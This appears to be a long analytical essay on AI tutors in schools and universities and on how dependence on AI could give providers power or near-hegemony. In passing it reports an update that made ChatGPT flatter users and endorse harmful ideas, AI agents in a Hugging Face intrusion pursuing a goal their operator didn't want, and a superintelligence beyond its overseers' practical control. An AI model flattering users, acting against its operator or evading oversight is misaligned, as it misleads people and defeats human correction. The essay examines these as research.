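In a trial at Harvard, Greg Kestin and co-authors taught two physics lessons to 194 undergraduates. For the first lesson, half the students worked at home with a purpose-built tutor based on GPT-4, and the other half attended an active-learning class. The groups swapped for the second lesson. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in the class, and spent slightly less time.

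The two results are compatible because the AI replaced different things. In Turkey, the plain chatbot could do the students' practice for them. At Harvard, the tutor replaced an hour in class, and the students still had to work through the problems. But the Harvard students took their tests right after each lesson, so the trial shows that they learned new material quickly but not whether they retained it.

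Researchers have paid less attention to whether learners can spot AI's mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a January 2026 study for Anthropic by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested a closely related skill. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to write short programs with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant, running on GPT-4o, finished only slightly faster. On a quiz afterwards without AI, they averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill programmers need to check what AI writes.

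Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write everything. However, participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The study was also small and covered a single session. AI agents can now complete far larger programming tasks than GPT-4o could, so a beginner today could skip much more of the work.

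None of these trials tested whether students still wanted to use other sources. The best clues about that come from countries and universities that have given AI to everyone.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia is trying to build the Turkish tutor's restraint into a national programme. AI Leap began in 2025 and is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and internet access to Estonian schools in the 1990s. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the pilot year covered 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, with a budget of €4 million, half of it private money. Participation is voluntary, but 99% of upper secondary schools took part, according to Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

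OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the students' app, ITI, on ChatGPT. If a student asks it for an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing its behaviour, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

Most students would have used AI anyway. Sutrop reports that 90% of upper secondary students had used it for schoolwork by early 2024, before the programme existed. The relevant comparison for ITI is therefore with an ordinary chatbot rather than a textbook, and the Turkish results favour a tutor of this kind over an ordinary chatbot.

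But students can still choose the ordinary chatbot, and many do. About 900 students tried ITI before its national release in January 2026, and they liked being asked questions. After the release, the most common complaint was that it asked too many. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, reports in *enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* that about 12,500 students opened accounts, 4,000 to 5,700 used the app each month in spring, and they rated it 3.07 out of 5.

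By autumn, AI Leap had extended the ITI app to more year groups, but only about 3,200 students used it each week, roughly one in six of those with licences. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reports that students preferred standard ChatGPT because it answered faster. Apolitical's figures imply that slightly more than 3,200 students used ITI each week in March, so weekly use had not grown as the programme expanded.

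The other source these students used was also AI. Visak told ERR that one group of students has consciously decided not to use AI, another uses whatever makes schoolwork easier, and a third uses AI deliberately to understand the material (ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*). The size of each group would be more useful for judging dependence than the number of accounts, but nobody has published it.

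Estonia doesn't yet know whether ITI helps students learn. Visak writes that the first year's data give no basis for claiming that it has improved results. A randomized trial that the University of Tartu is running with Stanford University and OpenAI should provide better evidence, with the first findings due by the end of 2026. A related study of motivation and learning habits covers more than 9,000 students. OpenAI supplies the model being tested, which is a reason to want the full data published.

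Teachers can't easily judge the app's effects either. Estonian law treats a student's chats as private correspondence, so teachers may not read them without the student's consent, as Visak explained in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. This protects students who use the app like a diary, but it also keeps teachers from checking whether a student worked through a problem or got the app to solve it.

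Estonia can switch providers when its agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027. AI Leap has opened a tender worth up to €2 million to run the service from March 2027 to August 2028. The winner must supply accounts for at least 20,000 students and 10,000 teachers, and may not train models on their data. Estonians wrote the 19 criteria, so they could use them to test another company's model.

Changing providers would still leave a foreign company's model in the classroom. In an assessment for AI Leap, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics identified 12 risks, including price rises, service failures and a gradual drift in values. The drift could happen if an app controlled by an outside company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The centre also warned that a domestic system might be worse and less secure, so a country of Estonia's size may have to accept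 a weaker tutor to have one it controls.

### California and El Salvador

California State University gave all its students and staff ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. The system has 22 campuses, more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, and its contract is OpenAI's largest with any higher education institution, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI*. The university paid $17 million for the first 18 months, without competitive bidding, and in May 2026 it renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year.

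California State University's first contract with OpenAI, signed in January 2025, barred OpenAI from training models on the university's content (*OpenAI Services Agreement*, 2026). The university could decline to renew by giving 30 days' notice, but it could leave earlier only in certain cases, such as a serious breach or an update that made the service materially worse. If it left, it could download its data, and OpenAI had to delete its own copies. The renewed contract is easier to leave, because the university can cancel each year with advance notice (LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*).

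Leaving may be harder than the contract suggests. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* lists continuity as the second reason for renewing, after privacy. It says that students and staff already used ChatGPT in their courses and daily work, after eighteen months of access, and that a new service would mean starting almost from scratch. Price is another reason. OpenAI charges about $1.60 per user per month, and the closest rival asked for $8. For the 675,000 users the new contract covers, the rival would have cost about $65 million a year instead of $13 million.

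Students are less able than the university to switch away from ChatGPT Edu. San José State University tells them that they can't move their data out of the service when they leave. The renewed contract lets graduates keep using it for up to a year. That may help them find work, but they could also start their first job still in the habit of using ChatGPT.

People can have access to AI without depending on it, though. The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026) reports that about 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts. Many of the rest may use other AI tools. CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) describes a survey of more than 94,000 students and employees in which 64% said AI had affected their learning experience positively, while 52% of faculty reported a negative effect on their teaching. The survey measured opinions, and the Turkish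 trial gives some reason to doubt students' opinions about their own learning.

The first contract made the university solely responsible for judging whether ChatGPT's output was accurate. But by April 2026 only 0.7% of students and 16% of faculty had completed the university's voluntary AI training, and 67% of students felt their professors didn't teach them to use AI effectively. People can learn to check AI in other ways, but the university could hardly rely on this training to teach them. The university says it will measure the effect on learning in the next phase.

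The University of California, the state's other public university system, followed that example in November 2026, when it agreed to buy ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty for $1.2 million (LAist, *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Many of California's future teachers, nurses and officials will therefore attend universities whose official chatbot comes from the same company.

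El Salvador's agreement covers younger students. In December 2025, the government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that xAI's model, Grok, would tutor more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Teachers are to remain in charge of lessons. Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that the two sides still had to develop rules on governance and safety. The terms it describes include regular audits but no exit provision.

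The government has reported excellent results from a pilot of virtual tutors in 171 schools, where students scored above the national average in reading, maths and science, according to San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola*. But the report doesn't describe a comparison with similar schools, and teachers' attendance rose from 76% to 97% during the pilot, which could have improved results without any AI. The pilot also may not have used Grok, because the country's digital tutors began in ten schools in 2024, before the xAI agreement. They now reach about 1,000 schools (Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*). The government plans to judge the national programme by international tests in 2029, after many of today's older students have left school.

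### AI literacy as power

Schools often respond to these worries by teaching AI literacy: how the systems work, how to prompt them and how to check their answers. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that this teaching is itself an exercise of power. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that systems of knowledge describe the world and also determine what people can say and whose claims are taken seriously. Teaching students to use AI "well" means taking the system's way of framing questions as given and training them to work within it.

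Lund and Teel examined four AI literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They found that all four treat the learner as a careful consumer of AI's answers. Lund and Teel would rather education produced "agents", who can also ask why a model frames a question in a certain way, whose knowledge its training text left out, and how the public could influence its design. By this standard, an expert programmer who uses AI only to work faster is still a consumer.

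The distinction is useful, but Lund and Teel's explanation for it is weak. They write that the frameworks' omissions reflect the interests of the institutions behind them, typically the same ones that create AI systems, but none of their four examples comes from an AI company. They also argue that every selection of knowledge is a form of power, which would apply to their own curriculum too. That doesn't refute them, but it leaves schools with a more practical choice between courses that help students challenge AI and courses that make it harder.

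One of Lund and Teel's exercises shows how difficult it is to learn independence from AI. A student asks a model for the dominant view on a controversial question, then for a dissenting view, and then for the perspectives missing from its training data. This may well produce something useful, but the student is relying on the model to identify its own gaps, and the answers still come through AI. Lund and Teel's advice to supplement AI with other sources, including oral traditions, would do more for independence.

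Some Estonian teachers already ask students to debate with AI, check its answers and compare its account of a subject with the original sources, according to Visak. Others have redesigned whole lessons so that students must show how they reached a solution. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reports that AI Leap has widened its idea of literacy from operating the tools to include understanding their effects on society and democracy. These are good answers to Lund and Teel because they don't assume that students should use AI at all. Visak says teachers should also decide when to ban it for the sake of learning.

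No one yet knows whether such teaching works. Jaan Aru, the neuroscientist who leads the Tartu trial, says that step-by-step guidance supports learning better but that students may not prefer it. A school can require step-by-step guidance in class, but at home students can use whichever chatbot finishes their homework fastest.

### From one class to a generation

The experiments lasted hours or weeks, so most of their numbers apply only to a class or a term. A student who scores 17% lower on one exam can relearn the topic. The lower score came from students skipping the work and not noticing what they had missed, and that behaviour matters more for society. If they did that in every subject for years, the losses could accumulate, or students could change their habits once exams exposed the gaps. The trials were too short to show which would happen.

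Some evidence suggests that experienced people lose skills too. In a study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Different patients or heavier workloads might explain part of the fall, and the AI only highlighted suspicious areas on a screen. But the clinics resemble society-wide dependence more closely than a school exam does, because the doctors had already mastered the skill and patients' health relied on it.

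In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) accept that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, but this does little harm because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry that language models could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, while still making mistakes in all these areas. The concern about mistakes weakens as models become more reliable, but the concern about losing these abilities remains, because people also use them to decide whether to trust a model at all.

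A society needs only some of its people to be able to do without AI, just as it needs only enough engineers to repair its power stations. In welfare or law, it needs enough people who still learn the rules thoroughly to train others and catch errors. Average test scores can't show whether there are enough. To find out, researchers would have to follow students into their first jobs, test them without AI every year or two, plant mistakes in the AI's answers, and record whom or what they consult when they are unsure.

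In the meantime, exams without AI give students a reason to learn and show teachers what they have learned. Many professors at California State have gone back to handwritten tests in class, mainly because they feared cheating. But such exams can't protect a skill for a whole career. The Polish doctors had qualified long before the AI arrived, so professions that want to keep their skills may have to test people again after they qualify.

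## When dependence is power, and when power is hegemony

The fourth premise is that when people can no longer do their work without AI, their dependence gives power to the systems or to whoever controls them. Dependence doesn't always give someone power, since farmers depend on rain and nobody can use it to give them orders.

### Dependence and alternatives

The classic account in sociology comes down to a short equation. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, so calling someone powerful means little without adding over whom. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

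power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The more B values something that A can provide or withhold, the more B depends on A. B depends on A less if B can easily get the same thing elsewhere. This dependence gives A power over B, which can go unnoticed for years because it shows only when A asks for something B doesn't want to give.

Suppose we score dependence from 1 to 5. The welfare office needs AI to get through its files, and changing products would take months of testing, so its dependence on the provider might be 4. The provider wants the office's fee but has thousands of other customers, so its dependence on the office might be 1. That gives the provider a power advantage of 3 over the office. The claimant's dependence on the office is 5, because she needs the rent money and no other office pays it, while the office hardly needs her.

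A big customer is in a better position. The Pentagon had other suppliers ready when Anthropic refused its terms, and Pentagon contracts bring a company money and prestige. If a state and a provider both score 5, neither has an advantage. But as Emerson points out, equal dependence does not cancel power. Each side can still get a great deal out of the other, and both have strong reasons to keep working together.

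The balance of power in one relationship can also shift because of another relationship. In Emerson's example, two children who have only each other to play with are equals. Then a third child moves in and befriends one of them, who now needs the old friend less and slowly comes to dominate. None of the three has to understand what is happening. A provider can gain power over a welfare office in the same way, just by signing up other customers.

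Records can add to the imbalance. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to systems that store everything a user has told them. If a user disputes a refused loan, the company can quote old conversations of which the user has no copy. The company has this advantage even if it never abuses its archive, and the advantage grows with every month of use. The argument is theoretical. Giving users their own copy would remove part of the problem.

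Emerson lists four ways to reduce a power imbalance. The welfare office could use AI for fewer tasks, or keep an alternative, such as caseworkers who still know the rules. It could make itself more valuable to the provider, perhaps as a showcase customer. Or it could negotiate jointly with other offices, so that the provider has to satisfy all of them or lose them all.

The weaker side can also change its own values so that the stronger side's demands no longer hurt, which Emerson calls cost reduction. For example, an office whose software can't use notes from interviews with claimants may decide that interviews were never important. The office is as dependent as before, but because it no longer resists, it looks to an outsider like a satisfied customer.

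### A useful, honest and indispensable AI

Suppose an AI system gives accurate answers and admits what it doesn't know, and no welfare office or tribunal can manage without it. Whether anyone then has power over anyone else depends on what power is.

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl says that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something he would not otherwise do. Dahl measures this as the difference between two probabilities. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power in this matter is 0.98. By the same measure, if caseworkers refuse 30% of certain claims on their own and 80% when the software recommends refusal, the recommendation has an effect of 0.5.

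This measure doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it can apply to influence that nobody planned. But it doesn't distinguish good advice from a threat, so an honest AI would score highest where it corrected the most mistakes. Dahl also limits power to relations among people, so the 0.5 would have to be the power of whoever set up the software. And once every caseworker uses AI, nobody knows what they would have done without it, unless the office keeps giving some files to people who work without it.

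The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three faces of power: making decisions, setting the agenda, and shaping what other people believe and want. Bahrami (2025) applies them to AI. A model that picks claims for review sets part of an office's agenda, and an AI tutor can shape a pupil's idea of a good essay. For Lukes, power over people works against their interests, so an AI that served claimants well would not have power over them in his sense. But it's hard to tell whether an AI serves people's interests if it has shaped what they think those interests are. It would help to ask claimants whether they preferred the human caseworker or the AI, if they had dealt with both.

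In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) holds that a person is dominated when another agent can interfere in their choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, making it more burdensome or misrepresenting it. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to, so the worker speaks freely only because the employer permits it.

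By this standard, the AI's honesty doesn't settle whether people are dominated. If the provider could make it less honest next month and nobody could stop the change, people would be getting honest answers only by the provider's permission. That would not be so if a regulator could detect and reverse the change, even though the answers were the same. Pettit requires only enough security for people to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social pressure sometimes provides it.

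*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) extends this view to AI in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, because people need those sectors to exercise their basic liberties. Explaining AI decisions better would not be enough, since a dictator who explains when and why he will interfere is still a dictator. Maas wants laws that give citizens "participation teeth", meaning formal powers to make developers and deployers act on what citizens tell them. But Maas attributes the power to dominate to AI systems together with their developers and deployers, which leaves open whom these laws should bind.

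Susan Strange, who studied the international economy, used the term "structural power" for the power to shape the frameworks within which others act. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) uses this idea to argue that power over AI lies in control of finance, computing infrastructure, supply chains, cloud platforms and standards. Herrera says AI becomes infrastructure when others organize their work around it, can't take part without it and can't replace it without serious disruption. The imagined system fits this description, so its controllers would have structural power even if they never gave an order. Electricity companies have such power too, which is one reason states regulate their prices and limit when they may cut people off.

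Pettit's account suits the fourth premise best, because it explains how a good tool could put people in someone's power without treating good advice as a harm. It also has the strictest requirement, that someone must hold the power.

### Whether power needs a holder

Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power. A company that didn't realize it could interfere would have the means to do so but not, strictly speaking, the power. Nobody knows about the mistake over the relative's loan, so nobody dominates the woman through it. But the provider knows it can change how its model treats income, and it can do so without knowing about the mistake. She may therefore be subject to that power and, separately, suffer from an error nobody has noticed.

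Some philosophers think that structures can dominate people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the idea to the labour movement's critique of industrial capitalism. A worker might be free to leave any particular boss but still have to work for one. Similarly, the woman could choose between chatbots, and the welfare office between providers, but neither could avoid AI. The entry also mentions warehouses where algorithms assign work and cut the hours of anyone who falls behind, and where workers usually can't contest these decisions.

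The usual reply is that agents dominate and structures only give them power. That fits the warehouse, whose owner chose the algorithm and could replace it. It is less convincing when AI agents at two offices have picked up a label like "complex" from each other, because no official wrote the rule or knows it exists.

Rafeeq Hasan rejects the reply and argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) that institutions themselves dominate, so labour law itself dominates the worker. Vrousalis takes a middle position. He argues that structural domination, as in patriarchy or capitalism, still has dominators, but that they need no common plan or shared intentions because social roles and norms support their power. His view fits the fifth premise quite well. Each office has power over its own claimants, and if all offices habitually trust similar software, a claimant gains little by going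 to another.

If domination is defined too broadly, it may become too common to be worth complaining about. A class of students could drive a professor out of the room if they all chose to, but no student can expect the others to join in. A homeless man who asks to use the toilet in an expensive restaurant faces people who probably would act together against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the diners and staff a latent team, meaning a group that is ready to act together. AI providers that could in theory all cut off a small country are like the students, unless a government could order them to do it.

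It therefore seems best to keep Pettit's requirement and to count an error as harm, not domination, when nobody can steer it. Such errors can be as bad as domination, but new limits on somebody's power won't fix them. The fourth premise then holds only where an investigator could name someone with unchecked control.

### Who can steer, withhold or revise

A candidate for that role would have to be able to steer the AI, withhold it or revise it.

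| Candidate | Steer | Withhold | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Through its answers, if it has aims of its own | By refusing a task | Not normally |
| Provider | Through training and built-in rules | Yes, unless it has published the model or a contract forbids it | Yes, sometimes overnight |
| Welfare office | Through instructions and settings | From its own staff and claimants | Only by changing settings or products |
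| State | Through laws and purchasing | By banning it | By ordering changes that the company can make |
| Claimant | Only through what she asks a chatbot | No | No |

The provider has the most complete set of abilities, at least while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes a model, others can keep copies that it can no longer withhold or revise, and any mistakes in those copies remain.

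*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) examines the power to revise AI companions, chatbots with a lasting personality that some people become attached to. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed sexual role-play from the app, and users returned to companions they described as cold and distant. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse harmful ideas, and the company reversed it within days.

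An AI companion's provider can determine how it behaves, change that behaviour or end the relationship, even though the relationship seems to be between only the user and the companion. If a friend turns cold, a person can ask why and expect an answer, but a companion can't answer for a change its provider made, and the provider isn't part of the conversation. Lange concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to encourage the commitments of a friendship in a product built this way.

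The provider has the same kind of power over a welfare office, though this moral complaint doesn't apply there because caseworkers don't expect friendship from software. An update that changed how a model reads bank statements could alter thousands of decisions before anyone noticed. Unlike Replika's users, an office can insist on advance notice, time for testing and access to the old version. It would still want the provider to be able to update the model, because the provider needs that power to correct the mistake about family loans.

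Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that users have neither exit nor voice, because they can't take their accumulated history to a rival company and providers change the rules without them. The claim about exit is too strong for large institutions, since the Pentagon left Anthropic. Stanger is more persuasive about checks that a company sets up for itself. Facebook created an Oversight Board to judge its content decisions, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Because he could bypass it, the board hardly counts as a check by Pettit's standard.

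Checks can also fail because nobody can use them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent system with far greater abilities than its overseers. Independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can understand what they do and change their mandate. People might have a formal right to override a superintelligent system but be unable to exercise it in practice, and reforming the institution would not close the gap in ability.

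A caseworker who has forgotten the regulations has a small version of this problem, since she is allowed to reject the model's recommendation but has no grounds for doing so. The people who can revise the model still hold the power. The model would hold it only if it pursued aims of its own and they could not correct it. The possibility is real, since the agents that helped to break into Hugging Face pursued a goal their operator didn't want. But there is no comparable evidence from welfare or the courts.

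### The Digital Gorilla

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what AI does, so it doesn't require AI to be conscious or to have legal personhood. States and companies also lack human qualities, but they count as actors because of their position and effects.

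In this view, regulators go wrong by treating AI as something familiar, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, borrows from product safety law and classifies systems mainly by how people use them. This draws attention to particular uses and away from the power that builds up across them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead trace five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) among the four actors and create checks and balances between them, as a constitution does.

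This could help with the woman's case, where each of five products might pass its own safety test while the combination fails her. It helps less in deciding who must act. A company has directors, assets and a procedure for making decisions, so a court can summon it, fine it and order it to change. A model that runs in a thousand offices has none of these, so any check on it has to be a duty of the provider or the offices. It is also unclear whether the actor would be the model, each product built on it or all of its running copies together.

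Lange's argument suggests another objection. If a provider can rewrite the fourth actor overnight, that actor looks more like a department of the provider than an independent power. A defender could reply that the provider sets limits without foreseeing each answer, much as a legislature creates an agency without foreseeing each decision. But the legislature remains responsible for the powers it gives the agency, and the provider should be responsible for the powers it gives the fourth actor.

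Another risk is that companies would welcome the idea. Bahrami warns that powerful groups could exaggerate AI's independence, or blame technical faults, to escape responsibility for the results. The idea of a fourth actor is therefore useful for noticing power that existing laws miss, but it is a poor basis for assigning blame while people still control the systems.

### From power to hegemony

Power becomes hegemony when it rests mainly on acceptance. In international relations, a hegemon is a state whose lead others generally follow. The United States was the hegemon among its allies after 1945. It supplied the main currency and much of their military protection, and it seldom had to threaten them.

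The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used the word "hegemony" for relations between classes. As Bahrami explains, Gramsci meant the intellectual and moral leadership of a ruling class, whose view of the world comes to seem like common sense. Subordinate groups then struggle even to put alternatives into words. But hegemony involves more than deception, because the ruling class has to keep adjusting to other people's interests to retain their consent.

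A monopolist doesn't need consent of this kind. People can hate the only water company in town and still pay their bills. A "singleton" could also do without it. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government or an AI, that can prevent any serious challenge to its position. Quasi-hegemonic AI has no such decision-maker, and governments could still challenge it, although they would have to give something up to do so.

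AI is quasi-hegemonic, in the sense used here, if it meets four conditions:

1. It is the main channel for knowledge or coordination in several core domains, such as welfare, adjudication, security and education.
2. Institutions can't stop using AI without serious loss. Replacing one provider with another doesn't count as stopping.
3. People and institutions accept it mainly out of habit, and not because someone forces them.
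4. No office or mandate gives it this position, and there need not be a single will behind it.

The definition doesn't mention harm or domination. Otherwise the fourth premise would be true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

An office limits power as well as conferring it, because it comes with duties and an understanding of what its holder may demand. In one of Emerson's examples, a dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the rule. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish his car, they would side with the lecturer. AI that became dominant through habit would hold no office, so it would have no such limits unless somebody added them later.

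### Older cases

Several older arrangements have some of these features.

| Case | Reach across core domains | Costly exit | Acceptance by habit | No office or single will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Mostly finance | Yes | Yes, with help from regulation | Partly |
| GPS | Wide, but only for position and time | Less than before | Yes | No |
| The dollar | Wide, but only for money | Yes | Yes | Partly |
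| English | Wide | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| The medieval Church | Wide | Yes | Yes, with force in reserve | No |

Credit rating agencies are a good comparison for AI as a source of knowledge. Three companies issue most of the world's ratings of how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed, so an investor who checked one agency against another often got the same bad answer. US regulators had also written ratings into their rules. In 2010, Congress told the regulators to take the ratings out, but the three companies kept most of the market, so their position evidently didn't depend on the official mandate alone.

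GPS, the American satellite navigation system, provides positions for drivers and precise time for telephone networks and banks. It has been mostly reliable, but the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. The European Union later spent billions building its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on one that a foreign military controlled. The US might never have used that control against Europe, so the spending suggests that governments share Pettit's concern. The case also shows that a rival system can reduce dependence on one supplier without reducing dependence on satellite navigation.

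The dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades. People use it largely because others do, and no international body now requires them to. But the US government can cut foreign banks off from dollar payments, and in 2022 it and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, held in several currencies. Widespread habit can therefore give one state great power to coerce others, even if it never uses that power against most users.

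English comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It is the main language of science, aviation and international business, and a scientist who gave it up would lose most of her readers. The British Empire imposed it on many people, but most people who learn it today learn it because others speak it. Nobody can withdraw English or issue an update to it. People who speak it badly are at a disadvantage, but by Pettit's standard the language doesn't put them under anyone's power.

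Quasi-hegemony is therefore possible without domination. The main difference between English and AI is that people can use English to disagree about whether a loan is income, while an AI system gives them an answer that its provider can change. AI might spread by habit, as English now does, and still leave its users exposed to whoever controls it, as GPS did.

The medieval Church had the widest reach of the five. It ran schools and hospitals, its courts ruled on marriages and wills, and people looked to it for the truth about the world. But popes and bishops held offices, so it was a full hegemon rather than a quasi-hegemon. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare the Church's control of knowledge with content moderation by today's technology companies, and find centralized gatekeeping and the exclusion of marginal voices in both.

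Their main historical evidence is the Church's treatment of Galileo, whom the Inquisition tried in 1633. By then the Reformation had already split Western Christianity, so the trial is better evidence of how a weakened authority defends itself than of how the medieval Church won acceptance. The finding that people now rely on AI more than they trust it is more useful here. Habit can keep people using a main channel they don't much trust, although people with little trust in it may leave sooner if a good alternative appears.

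### Bahrami's "AIgemony"

Bahrami's "AIgemony" is the nearest existing concept to quasi-hegemonic AI. It means influence that arises as people and AI act on each other, and that gives certain individuals the privilege of shaping "dominant narratives", simple stories that make an unequal order seem natural. Bahrami's example is the American Dream, the story that anyone can succeed through hard work, although in practice wealthy white people have a much better chance. AI can produce such stories quickly and fit them to each listener, whereas older forms of hegemony had to work through a common sense that everyone shared.

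AIgemony needs less ideology and fewer institutions than traditional hegemony, and it is harder for the people under it to see. It can also come about without anyone intending it, as when countries or organizations buy AI because others have it, whether or not they are prepared to use it. In this respect it overlaps with the fourth condition of quasi-hegemony. But Bahrami treats persuasion as central, and the eight-week experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot found very little of it. Persuasion is also unnecessary when a caseworker accepts a recommendation because she has forty files to finish.

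Bahrami also argues that AIgemony is unstable and doesn't automatically benefit the ruling elite. The tools that spread a dominant story also help journalists and activists check it, and translation can bring in ideas from elsewhere. This is plausible and a good reason not to assume that whoever builds AI will control what people believe. But the argument fits less well with the claim that subordinate groups are often unaware of their oppression, since people who don't notice it have little reason to use AI against it.

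The instability affects which stories and groups dominate, but not necessarily how much people depend on AI. The woman who uses a chatbot to fight the welfare office is using AI against an institution that has power over her. If she wins, the office loses some authority, and she has a good reason to use the chatbot again.

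## How dominance could arise without anyone intending it

The fifth premise is that separate decisions can make AI dominant even if none of them is meant to. "Unintended" could mean that no developer aims at this result, that nobody at all aims at it, or that nobody foresees it.

AI companies seek wide adoption of their own products. OpenAI has sold ChatGPT to California State University and would presumably be glad to sell it to every other university. A company may also want every welfare office to use its model, but quasi-hegemonic AI includes its rivals' sales, mistakes that the companies' models share, and caseworkers who no longer check the regulations. Most companies would prefer their rivals to fail, and none has to want this whole outcome for it to happen.

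AI could come to dominate without anyone, developers included, aiming at that outcome, even if people see it coming. Most drivers in a traffic jam expected it, though none of them wanted it, and researchers have published warnings about dependence on AI for years. Even if one executive secretly wanted to run every court and school, the premise would hold as long as the same dependence would have arisen anyway.

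### Nozick's protection agencies

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, calls an account of this kind an invisible-hand explanation. It shows how something that looks designed could arise without anyone intending it. Money is a simple example. In a barter economy, a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. It is easier to sell his bread for something many people want, such as silver, and trade that for shoes later. The more people accept silver, the safer it is for the next person to accept it. Eventually everyone uses it as money without ever having agreed to do so.

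Nozick's main example is the state. Suppose people live without a government and defend their own rights. They form groups whose members come to each other's aid, but then everyone is always on call, and one quarrelsome member can drag in all the rest. So some people start to sell protection as a business. Sooner or later, clients of two agencies have a dispute, and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick considers three outcomes:

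1. The agencies fight, and one keeps winning. The loser's clients move to the winner.
2. Each agency wins the fights near its own headquarters. Clients who live on the wrong side move house or change agency.
3. The agencies are evenly matched, so to avoid endless fighting they agree to let a third party judge such cases.

Whichever happens, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes, which is very close to a minimal state. The agencies were only trying to win customers, who only wanted to be safe. An invisible-hand explanation can therefore still apply when companies are seeking customers.

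The outcome with the shared judge is closest to what could happen with AI. Several agencies stay in business, but all their clients come under one system. In the same way, several AI companies could compete while the offices that use their models get much the same answers. One difference is that the agencies have to negotiate their common court, while models can become alike through similar training.

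The comparison fails at the central step of Nozick's argument. He argues that protection, unlike most markets, ends in a near-monopoly because the value of an agency's protection depends on how strong the other agencies are. A client of the second-strongest agency is at a disadvantage in any dispute with a client of the strongest, so customers leave the weaker agency, which weakens it further. This doesn't happen when two schools use different AI tutors, because pupils at one school learn just as much even if the other school's tutor is better.

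Nozick's reasoning fits security and the courts better than it fits schools, because there people use AI against each other. An army needs better AI than its enemy has, and claimants with chatbots put pressure on a welfare office to get its own AI. Even in these cases, his reasoning explains why everyone would need good AI, but not why they would all use the same AI.

Nozick also distinguishes two processes that can produce a pattern. A filter removes whatever doesn't fit, as when firms that refuse to use AI lose their customers to cheaper rivals and go bankrupt. In an equilibrium process, each party adjusts to its neighbours, and together the adjustments produce the pattern. A welfare office doesn't go bankrupt, so filters have little effect on it, and most of the drift toward AI would have to come from adjustment. This gives officials some room to resist, because they can keep human caseworkers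 for as long as the legislature pays for them.

Another of his examples, taken from Karl Deutsch and William Madow, shows how trust can grow without merit. When many people in a large organization give advice on many decisions, some will get a reputation for wisdom even if they are all guessing. If 1,000 advisers guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right. Similarly, a government that tried dozens of AI products on a few cases each could pick one that was just lucky.

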